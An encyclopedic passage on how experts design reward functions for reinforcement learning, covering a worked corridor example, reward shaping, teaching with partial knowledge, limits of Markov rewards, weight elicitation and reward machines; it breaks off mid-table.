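# Expert-Written Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

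## What it means for an expert to write the reward

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. When a person who knows the task, or a program with the same knowledge, writes this function, researchers call the process expert-driven reward design and the writer the expert, or teacher. The program that trains on the reward is called the learner, or agent.

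Most of the field models the problem as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard introductory textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a version in which time runs in steps. At each step the learner observes a state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the learner, then moves to a new state and returns a reward. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each possible next state. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A robot that gathers empty soda cans might receive +1 per can.

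Sutton and Barto treat the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside a robot. They reason that the reward defines the task, so the learner must not be able to change it at will.

### A corridor of five cells

For example, a learner might move through a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It has two actions, left and right. Each always moves it one cell in that direction, except that moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Moving right out of cell 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

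The state here is just the cell number. This is enough because nothing else about the past affects what can happen next, a condition called the Markov property. If the exit were locked and a key lay in cell 2, the state would also have to record whether the learner held the key.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, such as "always go right". Some policies give a probability for each action instead. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a learner that starts in cell 1 and walks straight out collects four zeros and then a 10 on its fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. If it takes one step back along the way, the 10 arrives two moves later and the return drops to about 5.31.

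The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state, and V* is its value function. The return from a state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, so the calculation of V* can start at the exit and work backwards instead of adding up whole runs. From cell 5, the best move gives an immediate reward of 10, so V*(5) = 10. From cell 4, the best move gives a reward of 0 and leads to cell 5, so V*(4) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Then V*(3) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, V*(2) = 7.29 and V*(1) = 6.561.

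The same arithmetic prices the mistakes. The last column below gives the return for one move left followed by optimal play.

| Cell | V* (move right) | Move left first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.561 | 5.905 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 5.905 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 6.561 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.1 |

Going right is better than going left in every cell, so "always go right" is the optimal policy. When the environment is random, the calculation averages over the possible next states but still works backward.

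The discount factor helps define the task. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and the robot shows no improvement. One problem is that escaping after ten thousand steps earns as much as escaping after ten. Similarly, if γ is 1 in the corridor, every cell is worth 10 and moving left does not reduce the return. A penalty of −1 per step, which the textbook describes as a common choice for mazes, would make faster escapes worth more.

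Two more of their exercises cover what happens when the designer adds a constant to every reward. If the task goes on forever, all values rise by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. In a task that can end, the constant can change the optimal policy. Suppose the corridor's designer adds 2 to every move. Leaving from cell 5 now gives a return of 12, but pacing up and down forever gives 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the optimal policy is never to leave.

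### Stating the task and teaching the learner

An expert uses a reward to state the task, so that the behaviour with the highest return is the one the expert wants. The expert also uses it to teach, so that the learner finds this behaviour in a reasonable amount of time.

Sutton and Barto say the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earned reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them while losing the game. They suggest putting prior knowledge about how to play elsewhere, such as in the learner's initial policy or value function.

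The corridor's original reward follows this advice exactly. It is also sparse, meaning that very few states carry any reward. In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) calls the all-or-nothing reward the easiest kind to specify, because the designer only has to define what counts as finished and reward that. However, it is hard for a learner to train on such a reward.

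An untrained learner that chooses left or right with equal probability takes 30 moves on average to exit from cell 1, while walking straight out takes five. That delay is manageable, but with fifty cells the average is 2,550 moves. Every reward is 0 until the first exit, so the learner cannot tell which action is better. As Devidze explains, without any reward it has nothing to update on and continues to act at random.

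Other layouts are far worse. If a move left sent the learner back to cell 1, the learner would need an unbroken string of moves right, which takes 62 coin flips on average with five cells and more than two quadrillion with fifty. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) note in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that in the worst case the slowdown grows exponentially with the delay before the reward.

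Even after the learner first finds the exit, it needs more runs to learn the value of moves further away. Q-learning, a common learning method, stores an estimate for each pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and each shift covers half the distance. The first exit raises the estimate for "right in cell 5" to 5 and leaves the others at zero. If the learner then happens to walk straight out on every run, the effect of the reward spreads back one cell per run. The second run raises "right in cell 4" to 2.25, the third raises "right in cell 3" to about 1.01, and the fifth raises "right in cell 1" to about 0.21, still far below its true value of 6.561.

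Devidze and colleagues tested a harder task similar to the corridor. The learner moves along a line, must pick up a key near one end, and earns a reward of 10 for moving right at the other end while holding the key. Q-learning failed to learn the task from that reward alone. It learned much better with each of three rewards that the researchers designed to help. The environment and the learning method stayed the same, so the difference came from the reward.

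In the corridor, the expert could add 1 to the reward for each move right and subtract 1 for each move left. The learner would then get useful feedback from its first step, and "always go right" would remain optimal. But the flat bonus of 2 per move was also an addition to the reward, and it made leaving the corridor suboptimal. A more detailed reward speeds up learning, but it also gives the expert more chances to misstate the task.

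In practice designers usually accept the risk. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, so experts replace it with a denser one, typically by trial and error. They call the denser reward overloaded because it has to both express the performance measure and guide the learning. They also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own textbook's rule by adding a bonus to the reward for one of their example learners to encourage exploration.

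Because one number does both jobs, separate names are useful. The task reward scores only what the expert wants, like the 10 at the corridor's exit. The designed reward is what the learner receives in training. The task metric is the measure people use to judge the finished behaviour, whatever reward produced it. In the corridor, it might be the number of moves the learner takes to get out.

### The expert as a teacher with full knowledge

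Devidze and colleagues give the strictest definition of expert-driven design, in which the teacher has "full domain knowledge". The teacher starts with a complete description of the environment and its task reward, works out the optimal policies and the value of every action in every state, and then writes a new reward function. The learner trains on the new reward and never sees the teacher's calculations. The researchers judge the resulting policy by the original task reward.

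For the corridor, this teacher knows the whole table above before the learner takes a step. The difficulty is expressing that knowledge as rewards. Devidze and colleagues want the designed reward to have three properties. The first is invariance, which means that any policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the task reward. The reward should also be informative, so that it helps the learner find good actions quickly, and sparse, which they use as a stand-in for being easy to read.

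A teacher who already knows the optimal policy cannot always give it directly to the learner. One use Devidze and colleagues have in mind is teaching people, for example in educational games or training simulators, where the teacher can award points but cannot directly set the student's policy.

In agent-driven design, the learner also generates extra rewards itself as it trains. It might, for example, add a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. In the corridor, such a bonus would draw the learner towards unvisited cells without anyone specifying where the exit was, but it would reward reaching an unvisited dead end just as much as reaching an unvisited cell on the way to the exit.

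A third approach is to infer the reward from human behaviour or judgement. Booth and colleagues list demonstrations, preferences and feedback as the usual data. A person might walk the corridor a few times, and an algorithm would look for a reward function that makes those walks optimal. Or the person might watch two runs and say which was better. People still supply the knowledge, but an algorithm works out the numbers, whereas in expert-driven design the expert chooses the numbers or the procedure that computes them from their knowledge.

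These boundaries are not sharp. Devidze and colleagues call the line between expert-driven and agent-driven design "blurry" when someone applies an expert's technique with very little knowledge. For example, an expert who knows only that the exit lies somewhere to the right could score the cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as a rough guess at their values and build a reward from those scores. The agent would still have to discover most of the solution itself. Many practitioners who tune rewards by trial and error are in a similar position. They know what success looks like and have some idea of what helps, but they don't know the optimal values.

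The idea of putting knowledge into the reward is older than these definitions. An early landmark is Mataric (1994), *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, which was based on work with mobile robots. In a later paper, *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), Mataric describes robots that learned to forage for pucks and to push a box together. She rewarded several goals separately and added "progress estimators", functions that reward or penalise a robot according to its measurable progress towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, examined how such hints, known as shaping rewards, can go wrong. They proved that shaping rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged if they take the form of a difference between numbers assigned to states, and they traced some well-known failures to shaping rewards that lacked this form. Singh, Lewis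 and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the measure of an agent's success, which they called fitness, from the reward it learns from. They defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected fitness, and this reward need not resemble the fitness measure. Barto also co-wrote the textbook's advice to reward only what you want achieved.

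## What the expert is assumed to know

Few real experts have the full knowledge that Devidze and colleagues assume their teacher has, and not every design method needs it. An expert might know the following, listed from what the field relies on most to what it relies on least: the task reward, the transition probabilities, the optimal policies and their values, the features the learner can perceive, and the learner's algorithm.

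### Five kinds of knowledge

Every method of expert-driven design starts from some version of the task reward. Invariance only preserves the optimal behaviour under the task reward that the expert supplied, so if that reward is wrong, a well-designed reward teaches the wrong behaviour faster. The task reward is easy to get wrong. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote an earlier complaint by Littman and colleagues that it is hard to choose a penalty for a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

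The expert needs the transition probabilities to calculate optimal values, and a mistake in them can turn a helpful reward into a harmful one. Suppose the expert adds 1 for pressing "right" and subtracts 1 for pressing "left" in the five-cell corridor, but the controls are reversed. Repeatedly pressing "right" takes the learner to cell 1 and keeps it there, for a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Even in cell 5, leaving is worth only 10 − 1 = 9, so the optimal policy is never to leave.

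Abel and colleagues also prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An expert who doesn't know which environment the learner will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward. The shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell are an exception, because they leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are, though badly chosen potentials can slow learning.

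An expert who knows the task reward and the transition probabilities can in principle compute the optimal policies and values, though in a large environment this may take too long. EXPRD, the design method of Devidze and colleagues, takes these policies and values as input. Under the reward it designs, every suboptimal action must stay worse than the optimal one by a margin taken from the true values. If the expert's estimates are so far off that the wrong action looks best, EXPRD will design a reward that favors that action. In the corridor, the margin between right and left is 1.9 in cell 5 but only 0.656 in cell 1, so an error of a given size is more likely to matter far from the exit. Devidze concedes that a good optimal policy may not be available in several real domains, and gives this as a reason to let agents design their own rewards.

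Fewer methods use knowledge of the learner, although a reward that suits one learner may give little help to another. With EXPRD, the teacher writes the reward once, without observing the learner's policy. In a later method, EXPADARD, the teacher observes the current policy in each round and revises the reward to suit it. In methods for learners that plan only a few steps ahead, the teacher also needs to know how far ahead the learner plans.

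### Why train a learner at all?

An expert who can compute the optimal policy seems not to need a learner. In the corridor, this expert could penalize each move by the value it loses compared with optimal play. Every move right would earn 0, and a move left from cell 3 would earn −(8.1 − 6.561) = −1.539. The learner could then pick the action with the highest immediate reward, without planning ahead. A shaping reward built from V* has this effect, and Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that it makes learning "trivial". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a known policy can be expressed even more directly, with a reward of +1 for the action it chooses and −1 for any other.

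One experiment by Abel and colleagues is circular in this way. They gave an algorithm two acceptable policies for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways, and it computed a reward that made those policies optimal. Q-learning found one of them much faster with this reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The researchers expected this because the two policies already contained so much knowledge.

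One reply is that the expert may be unable to give the learner the policy, as when the learner is a person. Human learners are a motivation for the theory, but Devidze and colleagues tested EXPRD only on simulated learners in two navigation tasks. The reply also applies to attackers who can tamper with a learner's rewards but cannot set its policy. EXPRD builds on optimisation methods from research on such attacks.

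The reply is weaker for machines, since an engineer can often copy a policy into a machine or train the machine on demonstrations. But it does hold when the policy depends on information the machine will not have. A simulator may track the exact position of every object, while the robot training in it sees only camera images. The expert can calculate rewards from the exact positions, but the robot still has to learn to act on the images.

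Another reply is that the expert may know the answer only in a simplified model. For the task with the key, Devidze and colleagues divided a continuous line into 20 segments, solved that version, and applied the resulting rewards to the full task. This is closer to engineering practice, where people often have a rough model they can solve. But their general method builds the simplified model by averaging the transition probabilities of the full one, so the expert does less computation but still has to know how the full environment works.

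In most real uses, rough knowledge may be enough. Neither Mataric's progress estimators nor trial-and-error tuning requires the designer to know an optimal policy. The circularity objection doesn't apply to designers who work this way, because the learner finds something they didn't know. But they lose the guarantees that come from exact values, so they have to use hints that are safe even when the numbers are wrong, or test the finished policy against the task metric.

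### When teacher and learner perceive different features

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a teacher who knows the environment and the true reward, but whose learner perceives only some of the features that matter. The learner imitates demonstrations instead of receiving a reward. It looks for a policy that matches the teacher's discounted sum of each feature it can perceive.

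One example is a row of five cells with no exit, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for being in each cell. The learner can perceive only whether it is in cell 3. The best policy is to walk right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. The mirror-image policy, which is to walk left and then alternate between cells 1 and 2, gives the lowest possible return. If the starting cell is random, both policies produce the same visits to cell 3 on average, so the learner may copy the wrong one.

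The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, one that alternates between cells 3 and 4. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between cells 3 and 2, which is much better than ending up at the far left.

To measure the danger, Haug and colleagues describe each state by a list of features and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights form a vector w*, scaled to length 1. A matrix A converts the true features into what the learner perceives, so any change v in the features with Av = 0 is invisible to the learner. The teaching risk is

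ρ(A; w*) = max ⟨w*, v⟩, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The risk is the length of the part of w* that the learner cannot perceive. It is 0 if the learner perceives everything that affects the reward and 1 if it perceives nothing that does. In the example, cell 3 has a weight of 0, so a learner that perceives only cell 3 has a risk of 1. A sensor for cell 4 would lower the risk to about 0.95, and a sensor for cell 5 to about 0.77.

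If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it perceives, the gap between their true returns is at most the risk ρ times the distance between their full feature totals. In experiments on 20-by-20 grids, learners with a lower risk performed more consistently, but many with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound is pessimistic.

Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the risk most. This worked better than adding random features and almost as well as simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which takes far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

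A learner that trains on a written reward can have the same trouble. Suppose the corridor's exit is locked, the key is in cell 2, and the expert gives +1 for each step towards the key and, once the learner has it, +1 for each step towards the exit, with −1 for steps the wrong way. If the learner cannot perceive whether it holds the key, moving right in cell 4 sometimes gets +1 and sometimes −1. Changing the reward values won't fix this, because the learner needs to perceive whether it holds the key.

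### When the expert is wrong about the learner

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines how much harm a teacher's mistakes do. The task is classification, not reinforcement learning. A teacher picks labelled pictures to teach a simulated student to tell moths from butterflies, aiming to get the student's error below a target with as few pictures as possible. The student keeps a score for each of 67 possible rules. When a picture contradicts a rule, the student multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate.

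Mistakes in the teacher's estimates of the student's starting scores do limited harm. If each estimate is within 20% of the true score, the final error is at most 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times the target.

Mistakes about the learning rate can be much worse because they compound. If η is 0.5, ten contradicting pictures reduce a wrong rule's score to about 0.1% of its starting value. If η is really 0.1, they reduce it only to 35%, so a teacher who assumes 0.5 will stop far too early. The researchers prove that a mistake, however small, can leave the student wrong at least half the time on some tasks. A teacher who underestimates the learning rate may show far more pictures than necessary.

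In their experiments, most failures came from stopping at the wrong time, so they suggest checking the student's actual progress. Noisy features and having few labelled pictures did less harm, as long as small changes to a picture rarely changed how a rule classified it.

These results don't apply directly to rewards, but some reward designers face a similar choice. For example, an expert who plans to remove a bonus after a thousand runs is also guessing how fast the agent will learn.

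### Does a suitable reward exist?

Even an expert who knows all of this may be unable to write the reward, because for some aims no such reward exists. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel and colleagues tested this for rewards that depend only on the current state and action, or also on the next state. They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

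One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. It could describe a cleaning robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall and can mop or vacuum on each visit. The owner wants the robot always to mop one room and vacuum the other, but doesn't mind which is which.

Suppose a reward depends only on the current room and action, and makes both acceptable policies optimal. One policy mops the kitchen and the other vacuums it, so both actions must be equally good there. The same is true in the hall, so mopping both rooms is also optimal, which the owner did not want.

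*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward exactly when it can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state and accepting every combination of them. Therefore, no such reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time but needs a full description of the environment. When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks with no suitable reward. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so the results don't show how often experts run into this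 problem in practice.

The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the robot's state includes the tool it used last, the owner can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 for each switch. A reward machine does this more generally, by tracking which stage of a task the learner has reached. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses the example of a miner who must find equipment, then find gold or platinum, then reach a market. The machine stores enough of the history for standard learning algorithms to work.

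Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which aims a reward can express. They define an aim as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the ranking prefers one or is indifferent.
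- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

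The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they guarantee that a utility function u exists for whole histories. The fifth lets the designer split that utility into steps, so that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is the usual formula for the return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

The robot's owner violates the fifth condition. If the robot has mopped the kitchen, the owner prefers it to vacuum the hall, but if it has vacuumed the kitchen, the owner prefers it to mop the hall. The condition rules out this reversal because multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can weaken it but never reverse it.

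More ordinary aims can fail too. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an expected total can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize its income while keeping its expected number of accidents below a limit. Plan A meets the limit and plan B earns more but exceeds it, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company must choose between two coin tosses, one that picks A or a very safe plan C, and another that picks B or C. The two tosses may both meet the limit, in which case the company prefers the one with B because it earns more on average. An expert could replace the limit with a penalty for each accident, but that would be a different aim.

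Later authors disagree about how much this settles. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the five conditions settle the reward hypothesis on its own terms. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that the result also depends on what it means to prefer one policy to another. Bowling and colleagues take it to mean that the preferred policy's outcomes are better from some point on, which Abel and Ho consider one natural choice among several.

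*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward cannot express a goal whose values are incomparable or have no common measure. The taxi company may care about safety, punctuality and energy use but have no view on how many minutes saved would justify a small increase in accident risk. It then has no complete ranking of outcomes for a reward to express, and an expert who writes a reward anyway has to make up the missing trade-offs.

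## Turning an aim into reward terms and weights

A chess program has wins and losses to learn from, but a taxi ride comes with no score. If the expert has only a general aim, such as "get passengers there quickly, cheaply and safely", they have to write the task reward themselves. The usual form is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a measurement of the run, such as its length in minutes, and each weight w sets how much one unit of it matters. The expert has to choose the measurements and then the weights.

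There is no established procedure for turning an aim into reward terms and weights. In his 2024 lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox writes "There are no best practices!" and sketches an approach instead. The designer picks the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, tunes the weights until the reward ranks outcomes as the designer would, and evaluates the result.

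In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) develop a similar outline into a formal process intended for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. They give a workflow, algorithms and proofs but report no experiments or user tests, so it is unknown whether non-experts can follow the process.

### From objectives to measurements

Shi and Knox's process starts with a list of everything the designer wants. The designer asks why each item matters, adds the answers to the list, and repeats this until only fundamental objectives remain. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are ways to save time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" are ways to save money. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" are ways to reduce collisions and passenger discomfort.

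A car that loses reward for being in traffic might take a 40-minute detour around a five-minute jam. If it loses reward for travel time instead, it can learn when waiting in a jam is faster than driving around it. Knox repeats Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the outcome rather than the way of reaching it.

The questioning could continue indefinitely, since saving time is itself a means to something else. The designer has to judge when the list is basic enough to stop.

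The designer next finds a measurable outcome variable for each objective. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration for time, dollars for cost, peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) for collisions, and a satisfaction score for discomfort. If nothing measures an objective, they advise splitting it into more concrete ones. If a measurement is unavailable during training, the designer can use one of its causes instead. If the learner could game a measurement, the designer can add others, so that gaming all of them at once would require roughly the behaviour the designer wants.

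One measurement may not be enough. Peak acceleration, for example, is high both in a crash and in an emergency stop that prevents one.

The designer also has to divide each measurement into rewards for single steps. Knox recommends finding a per-step version that adds up to the total for the whole run. This is easy for minutes and dollars, which the designer can penalize as they accrue. It is harder for peak acceleration, because two equal jolts have the same peak as one. The state would have to include the highest acceleration so far, and the designer would penalize the car only for exceeding it. The per-step rewards add up to the total only without discounting, and Knox advises against discounting in any task that ends.

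### Dropping redundant measurements

By this point the designer may have too many measurements, some of them expensive and some tracking the same thing. Shi and Knox choose among them with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it affects. The designer gives every variable a cost and marks the outcomes that the reward must account for. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The aim is to cover every marked outcome at the lowest total cost.

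Suppose the designer marks passenger discomfort and brake wear. Hard braking causes both, and sharp cornering also causes discomfort. Measuring discomfort takes 5 units of effort because it requires a survey, while brake wear takes 3, cornering 2 and hard braking 1. Measuring the two marked outcomes directly would take 8 units. Measuring hard braking alone would cover brake wear but not discomfort, because cornering also causes discomfort. Measuring both hard braking and cornering takes 3 units, the least that covers both outcomes.

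Shi and Knox prove that a selection works exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to a marked outcome. Finding the lowest-cost selection is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. If the designer doesn't know all the costs or causes, Shi and Knox suggest starting with a plausible selection and replacing high-cost variables with lower-cost causes until it fits the budget, although this may miss the best solution.

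The choice of measurements depends on the graph. If rough roads also make passengers uncomfortable and the designer left them out, the chosen measurements will miss part of the discomfort. The method can also conflict with the advice to reward outcomes, because measurements further up the graph, though easier to take, are often closer to how the car drives than to what the designer cares about. For example, hard braking makes passengers uncomfortable, but a car that loses reward for every hard brake may brake too gently when a pedestrian steps into the road.

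### What the weights mean

Suppose the designer settles on minutes, dollars and hard brakes. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number would not change which trip scores higher, so the weight on minutes can be fixed at 1:

score = −(minutes + a × dollars + b × hard brakes).

Here a is how many extra minutes the designer would accept to save a dollar, and b is how many they would accept to avoid one hard brake. With the invented weights a = 2 and b = 3, two routes to the airport compare as follows.

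| Route | Minutes | Dollars | Hard brakes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 6 | 1 | −45 |
| Back road | 40 | 0 | 2 | −46 |

The motorway wins by one point. If a were 2.5, it would score −48 and the back road would win.

Finding good weights by hand is slow. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They watched 15 pairs of video clips, each with the expert's preferred clip marked, and could check whether their weights gave that clip the higher return. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reward's rankings agree with the expert's.

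Participants who saw this score adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't. Agents trained on the final rewards of those who saw the score landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Finding the weights by asking questions

An expert may find it easier to choose between two trips than to name values for a and b. Suppose they know only that a lies between 0 and 5 and b between 0 and 10. On a graph, the possible weights fill a rectangle with an area of 50.

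Now someone asks, "Would you rather take the motorway or the back road?" If the expert picks the motorway, its total cost must be lower:

30 + 6a + b < 40 + 2b, which simplifies to a < (10 + b) / 6.

The boundary is a straight line through the centre of the rectangle, so this answer rules out half of the admissible weights. For example, it rules out a = 3 and b = 2 but keeps a = 2 and b = 3. A second question might be whether the expert would accept six more minutes to avoid one hard brake. If they say no, b must be below 6, and only 26% of the original area remains.

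Shi and Knox automate this. Their algorithm finds a central point in the remaining region, draws a boundary through it, and constructs a pair of trips to test which side the expert's weights are on. It needs O(n log κ) questions, where n is the number of terms and κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the error the designer will tolerate.

For three terms, a starting size of 1 and an error of 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 25. Cutting the error to 0.001 raises it to about 35. The O notation leaves out a constant factor, so these are not actual numbers of questions, but they show that extra precision requires relatively few more questions.

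The bound assumes that every answer is correct. Each question splits the weights that are still possible, so the expert can never contradict an earlier answer. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the method cannot detect a mistake. If the expert's true weights are a = 2 and b = 3 but the expert picks the back road by accident, the method permanently rules out those weights.

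Mistakes are likely because the questions that split the region most evenly can be the hardest to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range, but few people could tell the difference. Shi and Knox's algorithm can exaggerate the differences between its invented trips. However, once the region is small, all the remaining weights lie near the boundary, so the two trips still come out almost equally good.

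One remedy is to let each answer make some weights less probable without ruling them out, so that later answers can correct a mistake. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) does this by modelling the probability that a person picks trip A over trip B as 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The motorway leads by one point, so under this model the expert would pick it about 73% of the time.

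Questions can also be chosen for how easily the person can answer them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues favour questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared this approach with choosing questions to eliminate as many weights as possible. Real users could not tell the options apart in several of the questions chosen to eliminate weights, while the questions chosen for confident answers avoided this problem.

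### Questions about imagined runs

Invented trips are especially useful when real trials are slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that never runs the learner in its environment. In the first stage, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the objectives, write a small set of measurements as code, and guess the range of each measurement's total over a run.

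In the second stage, EARS creates imagined runs by drawing a random total from each range. For a pandemic policy, one imagined run might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and another might have more cases under milder rules. Among pairs of runs that differ in at most two measurements, EARS picks those on which the candidate weights disagree most, then fits the weights to the resulting preferences. An earlier method, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, also used "what if?" questions, but it needed a model of how the environment responds. EARS works without such a model, so some of its imagined runs may be impossible.

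The researchers tested EARS on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for diabetes patients and self-driving cars on a highway. Each domain had two target rewards for EARS to recover. One pandemic target, for example, penalizes having 1% of the population critically ill as much as the strictest lockdown. For the main baseline, they asked a language model to write the whole reward directly, giving it varying amounts of description. They then computed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between each resulting reward and the target on 500 recorded runs.

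In one set of tests, a language model read a detailed description of the target and chose between the imagined runs. EARS scored higher than direct prompting with the same description on five of the six targets. One of the largest gains was on an insulin target, where EARS scored 0.84 against 0.21. But its agreement was poor on one pandemic target (0.32) and one traffic target (0.20). With a vaguer description, closer to what a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 against 0.27 on the same insulin target but did worse than direct prompting on one traffic target.

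In the other tests, the preferences came from the target reward itself. With 2,000 noisy preferences, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin targets. These scores may be too high because the researchers evaluated EARS on the same recorded runs they had used to fit a substitute for the target reward. They needed the substitute, which they fitted to the target's rankings of those runs, because the target rewards could not be applied directly to imagined runs.

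When the researchers replaced the first stage's measurements with the environment's raw observations, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin target and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other.

No people answered questions in these experiments, and 2,000 questions is far more than most people would answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave a user study to future work and note that people may struggle to compare runs that could never happen. They also did not train agents on EARS's rewards because training required too many resources. The scores therefore measure how well those rewards rank existing runs, but not how an agent trained on them would behave.

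### Rewards with stages

Some aims depend on the order of events, which a weighted sum of totals ignores. People often describe tasks as a series of steps. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to specify the behaviour both as a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end, and as a table of rewards. 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards.

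The most common mistake was including an intermediate step in the goal, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. Five more people watched new videos that highlighted when facts stopped being true, and they did about equally well with goals (73%) and rewards (67%). In the first study, writing the rewards took about 1.8 times as long as writing the goals, and participants found it more demanding. The tasks were small and had no randomness, so the results may not apply to harder tasks.

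A reward machine lets the expert write down the steps of a task directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of stages, with rules for which events move the machine to another stage and what reward the learner gets in each stage. A separate labelling function detects the events.

For the corridor with a locked door at the exit and the key in cell 2, the expert needs two stages.

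| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no key) | Learner reaches cell 2 and takes the key | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (no key) | Learner pushes the door | 1 | 0 |
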